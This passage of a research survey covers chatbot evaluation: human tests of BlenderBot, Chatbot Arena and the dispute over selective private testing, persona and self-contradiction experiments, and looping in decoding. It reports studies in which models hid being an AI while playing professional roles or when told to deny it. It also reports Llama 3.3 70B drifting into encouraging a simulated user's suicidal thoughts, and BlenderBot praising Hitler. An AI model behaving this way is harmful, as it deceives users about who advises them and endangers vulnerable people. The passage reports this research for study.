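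Doğruöz and Skantze contrast these scores with the near tie that Facebook had reported, and suggest that a wider range of conversation exposed the chatbot's weakness. That probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because BlenderBot also lost at small talk, by 1.8 points on the preference question, close to the average of 1.9 for all 16 kinds of conversation. Something else about the pilot must have helped the human. The single tester knew which partner was the chatbot and waited about 30 seconds for each of its replies, and the human stranger had been told to be cooperative. The differences between kinds of conversation are also unreliable, because each partner had only one conversation of each kind and only five judges rated each pair. The pilot is good evidence that BlenderBot could not keep to a purpose when a user insisted on one, but it can't show which kinds of conversation are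 hardest.

### Five human tests of the same chatbots

The two studies of BlenderBot differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell what caused the different results. In *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022) kept the chatbots fixed and varied only the test. They compared the 2.7-billion-parameter BlenderBot with three variants: the same network without the minimum reply length, a network with 90 million parameters, and a 2.7-billion-parameter network trained only on Reddit, without the later training on conversations. The table shows how often the standard BlenderBot won when people were asked which chatbot or reply they preferred.

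| What the crowdworkers did | Against shorter replies | Against the smaller network | Against Reddit training only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatted, choosing between two replies at each turn | 74% | 49% | 93% |
| Compared two transcripts of chats with people (ACUTE-Eval) | 77% | 56% | 70% |
| Compared two transcripts of self-chats | 82% | 55% | 66% |
| Chatted with one chatbot and marked each reply | 55% | 59% | 64% |
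| Chatted with one chatbot and rated it from 1 to 5 at the end | 58% | 60% | 71% |

The choice of test mostly changed the size of the win. The winner was in doubt only in the comparison with the smaller network, where the results are close enough to 50% that chance could explain the one reversal.

But the margins vary widely. Asked which chatbot sounded more human, workers who chose between replies as they chatted favored BlenderBot over the Reddit-only version in 93% of conversations, while workers who read finished transcripts favored it in 54% of comparisons. Part of this gap comes from how wins were counted. The 93% figure leaves out the first turn and gives each conversation to the chatbot that won more of the remaining turns. If every reply counts equally, the figure is 81%. Smith and colleagues suggest that people easily notice when a reply ignores what they just wrote, but can miss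 it when reading a finished transcript. Differences in reply length are easier to notice when two transcripts are side by side than during a chat.

Public users of a chatbot are in the position of the worker who chats with it, rather than the worker who reads the transcript, so a transcript test may underestimate how much incoherence bothers them. Michelle Zhou, who runs the chatbot company Juji, made a similar objection to Facebook's test in an interview with VentureBeat. She compared the test to judging a meal by its description on the menu.

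Smith and colleagues also found that ratings of a single chatbot depended strongly on the day they collected them, perhaps because different workers were online, so they had to test all four chatbots at the same time to compare them fairly. Every conversation in the study ended after six messages from each side, so none of the five tests could show whether a chatbot would become tiresome over a week.

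### The Bot Battle

In October 2020 a small company, Pandorabots, had BlenderBot talk to the company's own chatbot, Kuki, around the clock for two weeks. Viewers watched on the streaming site Twitch and voted for the chatbot with the more human-like conversation. Pandorabots gave BlenderBot an animated body resembling Mark Zuckerberg, in a cap with the slogan "Make Facebook Great Again". Kuki was the new name of Mitsuku, one of the older chatbots that had scored 56% in Google's test of Meena. Its creator, Steve Worswick, had written its rules by hand over 15 years.

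Kuki won 79% of the votes. The BBC's *Robot Bores*, written while the contest was still running, reported about 15,000 votes and described some of BlenderBot's remarks. BlenderBot claimed to have "killed many people" and called Hitler a great man. It called someone named Lucy both its mother and its best friend. It said that it did not use Facebook and that Zuckerberg had created the TV series *Stranger Things*. These examples include failures that Facebook's researchers had listed, such as self-contradiction and invented facts, along with offensive remarks that a public product would need to filter out.

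Kuki also had faults. According to VentureBeat, it often steered the conversation back to familiar subjects and repeated the same quips. Viewers voted for it anyway. Some may have watched too little to notice the repetition, or minded it less than talk of killing people.

The vote is poor evidence about which chatbot was better. Pandorabots ran the contest and owned one of the contestants. It used a small version of BlenderBot because the large one would have cost $20,000 to run. Facebook told the BBC that it did not know which version this was or how Pandorabots had set it up. The voters could see which chatbot was which, and because they chose to watch, they may not have been typical users. The format may also have favoured Kuki. Chatbots that can hold a conversation with a person can break down without a human partner, as the Hugging Face system did in the ACUTE-Eval study. A program built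 from handwritten rules, like Kuki, is less likely to start producing nonsense when its partner does.

Pandorabots' chief executive, Lauren Kunze, told VentureBeat that the real aim was to get the industry to agree on how to measure chatbots. Google's Meena had come top on SSA, Google's own measure of how sensible and specific replies are, while Facebook's BlenderBot had come top on ACUTE-Eval, the measure Facebook used. Outsiders could not check Google's result because Google had not released Meena. Kunze wanted people to talk to the chatbots themselves and score several qualities separately, including consistency of personality. Verena Rieser, a researcher whose team had competed for the Alexa Prize, warned that users' scores are hard to interpret too. Her team's chatbot, for example, got a low score every time it mentioned Donald Trump.

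### Public voting on Chatbot Arena

The industry later adopted a shared public test, although nobody designed it to measure the qualities on Kunze's list. Chatbot Arena opened in 2023, run at first by the research organisation LMSYS and later by a company called LMArena. A visitor types any message and gets replies from two models, labelled A and B. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting that A is better, B is better, the two are tied or both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

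The site turns the votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each chatbot a strength π so that

P(A beats B) = π_A / (π_A + π_B)

If chatbot A has a strength of 3 and chatbot B has a strength of 1, A should win three votes out of four. A program finds the strengths that best fit all the votes, so it can rank two chatbots that have never been compared directly, provided that a chain of other comparisons links them. The site then converts the strengths to points, and a chatbot with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time.

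This design solves several problems with the earlier tests. Visitors ask their own questions, they don't know which model they are judging, and no developer runs the vote. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) reported in *Chatbot Arena* that the site had collected over 240,000 votes within months, and that its users' votes agreed well with those of expert raters. But a visitor can vote after a single reply, and a ranking built from separate votes can't reveal stock phrases any better than ACUTE-Eval could. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), a sceptical paper, argues that such leaderboards measure how persuasive answers to typical questions are, not how a system performs on a long, consequential task.

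### The Llama 4 case and the dispute over the rankings

In early April 2025 Meta's new model, Llama 4 Maverick, rose to second place on the Arena. 404 Media's *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* reports that users were puzzled because the model they could use did not seem that good. The ranked version was a different model that the public could not get, so the votes may have been sound, but they did not rate the public version. In a statement that Simon Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog, the Arena's operators said that the ranked version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer. They published more than 2,000 of the customized model's contests, added the public version to the site and promised to tighten their rules.

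Later that month, in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) showed that the case was part of a wider practice. They examined data on about two million contests and found that some companies tested many unreleased versions on the site and published only the score of the one they chose. Meta had tested 27 before the release of Llama 4. Many of the researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

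Testing many versions can raise a score even if none of them is better than the others. Because the number of votes is limited, each score is the model's true strength plus some luck. The highest of several scores tends to be a lucky one. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues secretly entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them.

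In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena disputed much of the paper. It pointed out that the two scores were within each other's margins of error. This is true, but it does not answer the criticism, since a company that keeps the higher of two scores benefits from that error. LMArena's stronger argument was that the gain is small. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said that this would shrink towards zero as new votes came in after release. The paper's estimates of 50 to 100 points came from a simulation with preset differences between the versions.

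But new votes cannot remove a second kind of advantage. Singh and colleagues entered two versions of a larger model, both of which had done well in internal tests. One scored 1097 and the other 1059, with nine models in between. Some of that gap may again be luck. If the rest is real, a company that chooses the higher scorer is choosing the version that Arena voters prefer, and that version will keep winning their votes. LMArena sees this as a benefit because it helps companies find their best model. Whether it also helps the public depends on how closely Arena voters resemble other users.

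Singh and colleagues observe that Arena's users lean towards software developers, and that a sample of 33,000 conversations from the site included dozens of questions about *Star Trek* but none about Chaucer. They also trained three copies of a small model, varying only the share of Arena conversations in the training data. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, the copy with no Arena data beat a rival model 23.5% of the time, and the copy with 70% Arena data beat it 49.9% of the time. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the score fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. LMArena objected that a language model, not people, had judged the ArenaHard contests. The experiment therefore shows that a developer can train a model for the kind of question Arena users ask, but it doesn't measure how many places the model would gain in the public vote.

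Singh and colleagues also called private testing an unstated policy that favoured a few large companies. LMArena replied that it had published its testing rules in March 2024, that any developer could use them, and that Cohere itself had tested nine unreleased models since January 2025. It promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would label the released model's score "provisional" until the model had collected another 2,000 votes. It did not accept the paper's main recommendation, to publish the score of every version tested. Willison thought LMArena's first reply did not address the problem, because companies could still try dozens of versions and leave the weaker scores unpublished.

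### Rising standards

The Arena's method has kept spreading despite the dispute. *DSArena* (2026), which collects blind votes on data analysis reports, lists similar sites for computer code and for questions about scientific literature.

In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (November 2026), Chen, Zheng and Zhu examined whether Arena votes keep the same meaning over time. They analysed 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all on pairs of models that had not changed during that period. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.7 percentage points a month, from an average of 17%. It rose in each of 14 pairs that met often in both years. The stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend in 2024. People had become harder to satisfy, but they still agreed about which model was better.

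The data contain no text, so the researchers could not check directly whether the questions had become harder. The increase remained after they controlled for language, subject and difficulty labels. It also appeared among votes from the same internet address, which suggests that individual voters had become stricter, not just that the site had attracted harsher ones.

A ranking can be accurate without showing whether users are satisfied with any of the chatbots on it. Chen and colleagues estimate that a typical model on the site in August 2024 would have beaten a typical one from May 2023 about 78% of the time. Yet visitors rejected both replies in 19.4% of contests at the start of that period and 20.6% at the end. Changing expectations also complicate the evidence from public use, because users may complain that a chatbot has got worse when only their expectations have changed.

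## Experiments on inconsistent self-descriptions

Short chats can easily miss self-contradictions, so researchers have run experiments that look for them directly.

### Why a chatbot gives different answers about itself

A language model learns to converse from text written by many people. *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training* (Li, Roller and colleagues, 2019) uses a network pretrained on about 2.2 billion Reddit examples to predict a comment from the thread above it. When a thread contains the question "What do you do for a living?", some of the replies come from nurses and others from teachers. The network learns how common each answer is, but it has no job itself, so its reply is a guess at what somebody might say.

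Suppose the network gives "nurse" a probability of 0.4, "teacher" 0.3, "engineer" 0.2 and "plumber" 0.1, and the program draws an answer at random in those proportions. If it draws twice, independently, the chance of getting two different jobs is

P(clash) = 1 − Σ pᵢ² = 1 − (0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01) = 0.70

Within one conversation the draws are not independent, because the network's input includes its earlier answer. Suppose the network repeats that answer 90% of the time and draws afresh otherwise. The chance of a clash falls to 0.1 × 0.70, or 7%. But a user who returns to ten such facts over a long chat would still meet at least one clash about half the time, since 1 − 0.93¹⁰ is 0.52. Real networks are more complicated, but the example shows how a small error rate per fact can produce clashes in many long conversations.

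A chatbot that always chose the most likely answer could still contradict itself, because the likely answers to different questions can come from different kinds of people. *I like fish, especially dolphins* (Nie, Williamson and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a chatbot called itself a stay-at-home mom. When the user asked how many kids it had, it replied that it had none yet but planned on getting married soon. Hardly anyone could truthfully give both answers, though many people could give either one.

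### Training against contradictions

Li and colleagues tested whether a network can tell a contradiction from a consistent reply. They gave it a statement and two possible continuations, one of which contradicted the statement, and counted the continuation with the lower perplexity as the network's choice. In one example, a speaker likes watching baseball but does not like running. The network rated "I love running" slightly more likely than "I despise running".

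When the choice was between a contradiction and a neutral sentence, the network rated the neutral sentence more likely only 18% of the time. The researchers suspected that contradictions look likely because they share so many words with the original statement. The network's perplexity on ordinary conversations was 11.4, about as good as the best systems of the time, so the standard score did not reveal the problem.

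Ordinary training raises the probability of each word in a real reply. The remedy, unlikelihood training, also lowers the probability of each word in a bad one. For a conversation x and a contradictory reply with words y₁, y₂ and so on, the added penalty is

L_UL = −Σ ln(1 − p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁))

A word in the contradiction adds 2.3 to the penalty if the network gives it a probability of 0.9, but only 0.01 if the probability is 0.01. The total loss is the ordinary loss on consistent replies plus this penalty multiplied by α, a weight the developer sets. The contradictory examples came from an existing collection of sentence pairs that crowdworkers had helped to label.

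After this training, the network ranked the neutral sentence above the contradiction in 78% of pairs, up from 18%. The average perplexity of the contradictions rose from 12.5 to 249, while perplexity on ordinary conversations rose only from 11.4 to 11.9. The gain was smaller when the input was a full conversation, from 37% to 70%, so the network still ranked the contradiction higher in 30% of those pairs.

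All of these figures are for replies that the researchers supplied. Nie and colleagues point out that the study did not measure how often the network contradicted itself when generating its own replies.

### DECODE, a detector for contradictions

In the DECODE project (short for dialogue contradiction detection), Nie and colleagues collected data for a program that could find contradictions in any conversation. Crowdworkers received excerpts from conversations between people and added one or two messages so that the last one contradicted something the same speaker had said. They also marked the earlier messages it contradicted. The researchers collected 17,713 of these conversations and, for testing, used only those in which three other workers all confirmed the contradiction. They also added an equal number of conversations without contradictions.

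The detector is a language model that the team trained to compare two messages. It pairs the latest message with each earlier message by the same speaker and estimates the probability that the two conflict. It reports a contradiction if the highest estimate exceeds 0.5.

The detector was right on 93% of the conversations written by crowdworkers. A simpler design, which took in the whole conversation at once, was right on 97%. On 764 conversations between people and chatbots, however, the detector was right 85% of the time and the simpler design 70%. The team then deleted the earlier messages that made the last one a contradiction. The detector correctly classified 78% of these edited conversations as free of contradiction, compared with only 34% for the simpler design. The simpler design had apparently learned what crowdworkers' invented contradictions look like, without learning to compare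 the statements.

Even the better detector raised many false alarms on complete chat logs. People had marked 381 of the 8,933 messages in the logs as contradictions. The detector found 283 of these (74%), but it also wrongly flagged about 900 other messages, so only 24% of its flags were correct.

The detector was more useful for comparing chatbots. Across several types of chatbot, its average score correlated at 0.81 with the rate of contradictions that people found. False alarms matter less in such comparisons, as long as they are about equally common for every chatbot. But most of the systems came from the same Facebook project, so the correlation may not hold for very different designs.

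The team also used the detector to choose BlenderBot's replies. The chatbot generated several candidates, and the program picked one that the detector did not flag, if there was one. The table shows the percentage of replies that contained a contradiction, as judged by the detector and by people. The rates are much higher than in an ordinary chat because the team picked conversations in which contradictions were common.

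| How BlenderBot generated candidates | Detector's verdict, before → after | Human verdict, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the most likely replies | 38.1% → 22.7% | 38.3% → 32.0% |
| Random sampling from the 40 likeliest words | 29.0% → 1.1% | 31.8% → 25.6% |

With random sampling, the detector found almost no contradictions, but people still found one in a quarter of the replies. The program had selected replies that the detector passed, including those with contradictions it missed. A developer who uses the same automatic score to improve a chatbot and to grade it will overestimate the improvement. The human figures still show a real but modest improvement.

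### Taking on the other speaker's identity

A chatbot can also confuse itself with the person it is talking to. The first BlenderBot's tendency to claim whatever its user claimed is a mild form of this. Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues (2021), in *Am I Me or You?*, measured the problem in LIGHT, a fantasy role-playing game. The chatbot's input included its character's name and description, its partner's name and the setting. In one conversation, a chatbot playing a guest told a thief, "I am your thief! I am here to steal from you!"

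For each version of the chatbot, crowdworkers held 100 conversations, marked every reply in which it mistook its own identity, and then rated how engaging it was from 1 to 5. BlenderBot, with extra training on the game, made this mistake in 6.5% of replies and at least once in 35% of conversations. Human players made it in 1.3% of replies and 5% of conversations.

The standard version of the model could process only the last 128 tokens, so its character's description might have been cut off. Shuster and colleagues raised the limit to 1,024 tokens, enough to fit every conversation in full. The errors did not decrease, even though the model now had the whole description in its input.

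The researchers also trained a classifier to guess which character had written a message. It picked the right character out of 427 almost 90% of the time. They used it in several of the remedies below.

| Version | Replies with mistaken identity | Conversations with mistaken identity | Engagingness (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard BlenderBot | 6.5% | 35.1% | 4.04 |
| Longer input | 7.4% | 38.4% | 4.16 |
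| Classifier picks among finished replies | 5.6% | 34.7% | 4.14 |
| Unlikelihood training on all wrong-character words | 10.5% | 43.0% | 3.87 |
| Extra training to name the speaker | 10.0% | 49.0% | 4.21 |
| Second look at the character's details | 4.8% | 28.4% | 4.18 |
| Second look, longer input | 4.0% | 23.8% | 4.34 |
| Second look, and classifier picks | 2.2% | 14.7% | 4.24 |

The most effective single change was redesigning the network to process the character's details again, separately, after processing the conversation and before choosing each word. Combined with the classifier, this cut mistaken replies by about 65%. With only 100 conversations for each version, small differences in the table may be due to chance, but a fall from 35% of conversations to 15% is too large to be explained that way.

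Unlikelihood training appeared to make the problem worse. The researchers suggested that penalising some wrong words left the network with many others that expressed the same mistake. This experiment differed from the earlier one in that it penalised the network's own replies and used a classifier to choose the words, but it still shows why a remedy needs testing in live conversation.

Confusion about identity had little visible effect on the engagingness ratings, so they would have been a poor way to detect the problem. The version that confused its identity in 49% of conversations scored 4.21, almost the same as the version that did so in 15%. Workers did notice the mistakes when the form included a question about them.

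### What a fixed assistant character has changed

Developers now train assistants to answer as one particular character, an AI that helps people, which removes most of the uncertainty in the toy example. When someone asks an assistant about its job, "I'm an AI" is by far the most likely answer, and it is true. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025) tested 16 open-weight models (which anyone can download) with four questions about their knowledge and expertise. Under neutral instructions, the models identified themselves as AI in more than 99.8% of replies.

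The same models disclosed that they were AI in only 36% of replies when the system prompt gave them a profession. On the opening question, the rate was 35% for a financial adviser but 4% for a neurosurgeon. Adding an instruction to answer honestly about their "true nature" raised disclosure from 23% to 67%, while a general instruction to be honest raised it only to 26%. The models could evidently give the right answer, but they often kept to the role instead. This failure differs from BlenderBot's confusion because an operator may want the model to play a role, but the user may still believe that a human expert gave the advice.

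*RealityTest* (2026) used questions from about 750 people in 49 countries. The researchers showed them a situation, such as a customer service chat, and asked what they would say next to find out whether they were talking to an AI. Participants asked directly in only 31% of responses. In others, they gave the chatbot a task or asked about its personal life, and 37% of responses contained no explicit test. Machine-written questions were much less varied.

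The team then put the direct questions to 17 text models, each playing a role but not told to hide that it was an AI. The rate at which models disclosed this ranged from 8% to 92% of replies, with GPT-4o at 13% and the newer GPT-5.1 at 86%. The benchmark counts evasive answers as failures to disclose, so the other replies were not all lies.

The wording of the question explained 26% of the variation between text replies, while the choice of model explained 18%. A test with a few standard questions could therefore give the wrong impression of how a model will answer the public. The operator's instructions mattered even more. Claude Opus 4.6 disclosed that it was an AI in close to 90% of replies when it had no role, but in under 5% when its prompt included "Never say you are AI."

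### Naming the wrong maker

Some assistants also misidentify the company that made them. In *STEMMA*, Krishna and Jain (2026) asked 16 models indirect questions, such as how a museum label 50 years from now would name the assistant's developer. If the answer was vague, another language model asked up to three increasingly direct follow-up questions. Each model had 90 or 120 conversations, depending on whether it could take images.

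MiniMax-M2.5 directly claimed a false identity in 82% of conversations, the highest rate, followed by Qwen3.5-Plus at 74%. The rates for GPT-5.4 Nano, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 3.3 70B were at or near zero. Most of the wrong answers named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Krishna and Jain suspect that some models learned these identities by training on the outputs of other companies' models. Web text also contains many chatbot replies, so training on it could have the same effect.

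The error rate fell in newer versions, from 61% in Kimi K2.5 to 11% in K2.6, and from 74% in Qwen3.5-Plus to 14% in Qwen3.6-Plus. This suggests that developers can largely correct the error when they train for it.

The high figures probably overstate what users would see. The questions were designed to mislead, and most came with the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant", whereas a company can name the assistant in its product's prompt. A language model also gave all the final verdicts. When the researchers checked some by hand, they found it did not consistently separate direct false claims from hedged or playful ones.

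*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found fewer errors in four models that reason before they reply. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 gave the correct model family in 314 of 320 trials, although none gave its exact name. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which do not reason first, were easily confused.

### Drift over long conversations

*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites an experiment in which an older model, LLaMA-2-70B, drifted significantly from its persona within eight rounds of talking to itself. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes how the growing conversation could outweigh the system prompt, a possible cause of drift much like the one Shanahan and colleagues proposed.

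Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, tested seven newer models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, in conversations of more than 100 rounds. Each model played eight fictional characters, such as Michael Scott from *The Office* and the vampire Lestat. In half of the conversations, the user asked interview questions about the character, and in the other half, the user sent requests that real people had made to chatbots, such as for a shortbread recipe. The researchers cut each conversation off at ten different points and asked the model the same test questions at each.

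The models stayed in character less as the conversations went on, and the decline was steeper when the user asked for help with tasks. Their answers to a personality questionnaire became less like the character's and more like those the same model gave with no persona.

The longest conversation ran to about 110,000 tokens, less than half of what that model could take in, so the description of the character was always in the input. The inconsistency was therefore not the "goldfish memory" of 2020. An LLM judge scored most of the replies, and its agreement with one of the researchers on a sample of 250 was reasonable (kappa = 0.65).

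A chatbot can also stop keeping to its assistant character. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had three open-weight models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded the network's average internal activity for each role. They then subtracted the average across the roles from the average for the model's normal behaviour. The difference is a direction in the network's internal activity, and a reply's position along it shows how closely the model is keeping to its assistant character.

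Coding and practical questions kept the models near the assistant end. The models moved away from it when users were emotionally vulnerable or pressed them to reflect on how they work. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B drifted until it encouraged suicidal thoughts. Limiting how far the network's activity could move along the axis reduced such replies. Lu and colleagues conclude that training steers a model towards the assistant character but "only loosely tethers" it there.

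Drift can therefore go in either direction. A model given a character only through its prompt tends to revert to the assistant, and certain subjects can lead the assistant to adopt another character. A test that covers only recipes and code would miss the second kind of drift.

### Training for consistency

Developers can also train a model to stay in character for longer. *OSPD* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used two copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. One copy received a character profile of about 2,000 tokens and the other a summary of about 100. The copy with the summary wrote replies in long conversations, and training moved its word probabilities towards those of the copy with the full profile. Because it trained on its own replies, it could learn to recover from its mistakes.

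On a 100-point scale, consistency with the profile fell from 88 after 10 turns to 83 after 60. It fell from 82 to 60 with ordinary training on example conversations, and from 86 to 74 with reinforcement learning that rewarded consistent replies. A test that ended after 10 turns would have shown the three methods at most six points apart.

In 8% of the 60-turn conversations that the researchers inspected by hand, the model still invented conflicting details about its past. Beyond 60 turns, every method declined faster, and the model might contradict something it had written more than 40 turns earlier. Xu and colleagues give no figures for this decline, which they attribute to the limited amount of text the model can take in. But Luz de Araujo and colleagues saw personas fade well within that limit, so it is unlikely to be the only cause. Human judges saw only five-turn conversations, so the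 evidence about long ones comes mainly from automatic scores.

### Assigned characters and artificial questioners

Most of these experiments give the chatbot a character and then check its replies against the description. This makes errors easy to count, but most people who use a general assistant have not given it a character and have no description to check its replies against. For example, BlenderBot 3 claimed to be a plumber in public use, though nobody had told it to be one.

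The questioning in these experiments is artificial too. Luz de Araujo and colleagues fixed the user's messages in advance, so no one could object when the chatbot playing a vampire began to sound like a help desk. A real user might have reminded it of its role or ended the conversation. Xu and colleagues trained their model with another language model as its partner, and about 30% of the partner's messages probed the character's profile. In the DECODE study, the researchers told some of the paid workers to try to make the chatbots contradict themselves. Even the participants in *RealityTest* only imagined that they needed to know who was replying.

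These choices can raise or lower the measured error rate. Goading and constant questions about the character will expose more contradictions than an ordinary chat would. The 100-round conversations were also longer than 99.99% of those in WildChat, a large collection of real chatbot logs. But a paid worker with a short task has little reason to press a chatbot for hours about what it really is, as some early users of Bing's chatbot did before its "Sydney" persona appeared.

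## Experiments on repetition and loss of coherence

A chatbot that never contradicts itself can still keep repeating one sentence, ask for information the user has already given, or lose track of a request. Researchers have reproduced each of these failures in controlled experiments.

### How a reply gets stuck

Loops are common when the decoding procedure looks for the most likely text. Language models learn that a recent phrase is likely to appear again, and each repetition makes another more likely. The table gives invented probabilities for a chatbot that has just written "I don't know." For simplicity, it treats the whole next sentence as a single choice.

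| Copies so far | Probability of another copy | Probability of the likeliest new sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.93 | 0.02 |

A program that always picks the most likely sentence writes the second copy because that copy is slightly more likely than any other sentence, and then never stops repeating it. A program that picks sentences at random, in proportion to their probabilities, has only a 12% chance of reaching a fifth copy (0.30 × 0.55 × 0.80 × 0.93), but if it does, it will probably keep repeating the sentence for some time.

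Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) measured repetition in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. They had GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, continue thousands of passages from the web. When GPT-2 always chose the most likely next word, nearly three-quarters of the continuations ended in a repeated phrase. With beam search, which extends several candidate texts at once and keeps the most probable, nearly 30% still ended this way. Fewer than 1% of texts written by people did.

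The looping text had a perplexity of about 1.5, compared with about 12 for the human text, which means the network assigned much higher probabilities to the words in its own loops. People rarely choose the most predictable next word many times in a row, so a program that searches for the most probable text produces text unlike theirs.

Drawing tokens at random avoids most loops but can produce nonsense. GPT-2 chooses among about 50,000 tokens, and most of them are wrong at any given point. Each wrong token has a tiny probability, but if these probabilities add up to 5% at each step, a reply of 60 tokens has about a 95% chance of containing at least one wrong token.

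Holtzman and colleagues proposed nucleus sampling, also called top-p sampling, to remove these unlikely words while keeping some randomness. For each new word, the program

1. sorts the possible words from most to least likely;
2. goes down the list, adding up the probabilities, until the total reaches a chosen threshold p;
3. discards every word below that point;
4. rescales the remaining probabilities so that they sum to 1, and draws one word at random.

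In a textbook example, the phrase "So long and thanks for" is followed by "all" with a probability of 0.44, "the" with 0.33, "your" with 0.15 and "that" with 0.08. If p is 0.9, the program keeps the first three words, whose probabilities add up to 0.92, and discards "that". Dividing by 0.92 gives new probabilities of 0.48, 0.36 and 0.16. The program may keep only one word where the next word is obvious, and hundreds where many words would fit. With p at 0.95, GPT-2's continuations ended in loops about as rarely as human text did.

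Nucleus sampling can't stop a loop once a reply has repeated itself many times. In the last row of the table, the repeated sentence has a probability of 0.93, so it would be the only candidate left with p at 0.9.

Developers also adjust the temperature, T. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results. At a temperature of 0.5, probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. At temperature 0, the program takes the most likely word.

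### Loops in models that reason

Loops became less common as models grew and their training data improved, but they returned with models that write out long reasoning before they answer. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave open-weight models problems from the AIME, a math contest for high-school students. They counted a response as looping if the same run of 30 words or tokens appeared at least 20 times.

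At temperature 0, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 76% of responses, and a version with 32 billion looped in 37%. Both had learned from reasoning written by a larger model, DeepSeek-R1. Another small model, OpenThinker3-1.5B, looped in 30% of responses, while its teacher model looped in only 4%. A student that copied its teacher perfectly would loop no more than the teacher, so the researchers concluded that errors in learning were a main cause. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51% of attempts at hard problems and 13% at easy ones.

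To see how such errors could cause loops, Pipis and colleagues trained small networks to find a route through a diagram. Five paths led from a central point, and only one reached the goal. In the training examples, a walker took the correct path with probability 0.7 and went back to the start with probability 0.3. Going back is easy to learn, but the correct path is hard to identify. A network that can't tell the five paths apart divides the 0.7 among them, giving each 0.14. Going back is then the most likely step, so at temperature 0, where the network always takes the most likely step, it keeps returning to the start. The trained network reached the goal only 5% of the time at this setting, compared with 20% for guessing. A reasoning model may do something similar when it restates a known fact because it can't find the next step of a proof.

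In another version, the training examples showed random attempts at the paths until one worked, so there was nothing hard to learn. The network still slightly favoured some paths, and its first choice stayed the same on 80% of consecutive visits to the centre. At temperature 0, it kept retrying the same paths and reached the goal 44% of the time, compared with about 99% with random sampling.

A higher temperature removed most of the loops but did not correct the underlying errors. In a version of the first task that allowed some exploration, the network averaged 67 steps at temperature 1, while a perfect learner would have taken 25.

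These looping rates are much higher than users should expect. Most providers of such models recommend a higher temperature to avoid loops, and the study tested only small and medium-sized models, mainly on contest math. However, large commercial models can also loop, as Google's Gemini did in public use.

### Asking what the user has already answered

A chatbot can also repeat itself in a well-formed reply. One common remedy prevents it from reusing any sequence of a set length, such as four words, from the conversation. This stops exact copies, but it can't stop the chatbot from asking "What do you do for a living?" after the user has said "I'm a nurse", because the two sentences share no such sequence.

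Mai and Carson-Berndsen (2023), in *I already said that! Degenerating redundant questions in open-domain dialogue systems*, studied this failure in BlenderBot 2, which already used four-word blocking. They started each of 50 conversations with 25 turns from a chat between people, then had crowdworkers continue it with the chatbot for 40 more turns. Other workers, who could see the entire conversation, judged 27.2% of the chatbot's questions redundant because the chatbot had already asked them or the user had already volunteered the answer.

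Redundant questions became more common as conversations got longer. When the chatbot talked to itself, a classifier marked 18.4% of its questions as redundant at turn 30 and 26.5% at turn 65. Tests of the first BlenderBot had mostly used conversations of about 14 turns. The most common redundant questions were about pets, jobs, studies and music, much like the most common questions in the training data.

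Part of the problem was that BlenderBot 2 took in only the last 128 tokens of the conversation. A related model with a limit of 1,024 tokens had a redundancy rate of 10.4% at turn 30, compared with 18.4% with the shorter limit. But BlenderBot 2 also received short notes about the user, which another model extracted from the whole conversation, and it still often asked questions that its input already answered.

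To teach the chatbot to use the notes, Mai and Carson-Berndsen built training examples from real questions and replies in conversations between people. If someone asked "Do you have kids?" and the other person said they had two girls, the researchers made two examples. In one, the notes did not mention children, and training raised the probability of the question. In the other, they added the note "I have two girls", and unlikelihood training lowered that probability. Human annotators removed unsuitable notes, leaving about 50,000 pairs.

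This training reduced the share of redundant questions from 27.2% to 11.4%. Adding a classifier that rejected candidate replies containing redundant questions lowered it to 8.7%. The classifier alone lowered the share only to 15.4%, partly because sometimes all the candidates contained a redundant question.

The retrained model's perplexity on "What do you do for a living?" rose from about 2 to 68.5 when the notes said the user was a software engineer, but only to 3.4 when they said the user was still in high school. The model had learned to recognise direct answers better than answers it had to infer.

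The researchers measured the 8.7% rate by returning to points in earlier conversations where the original chatbot had asked a question and having the repaired version write one instead, forcing it to ask if necessary. In live use, it might have asked fewer questions or led the conversation somewhere else. The automatic test also gave too low a rate. After unlikelihood training, the classifier found a rate of 7.5% in self-chats, while human judges found 11.4% in conversations with crowdworkers.

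### Requests spread over several messages

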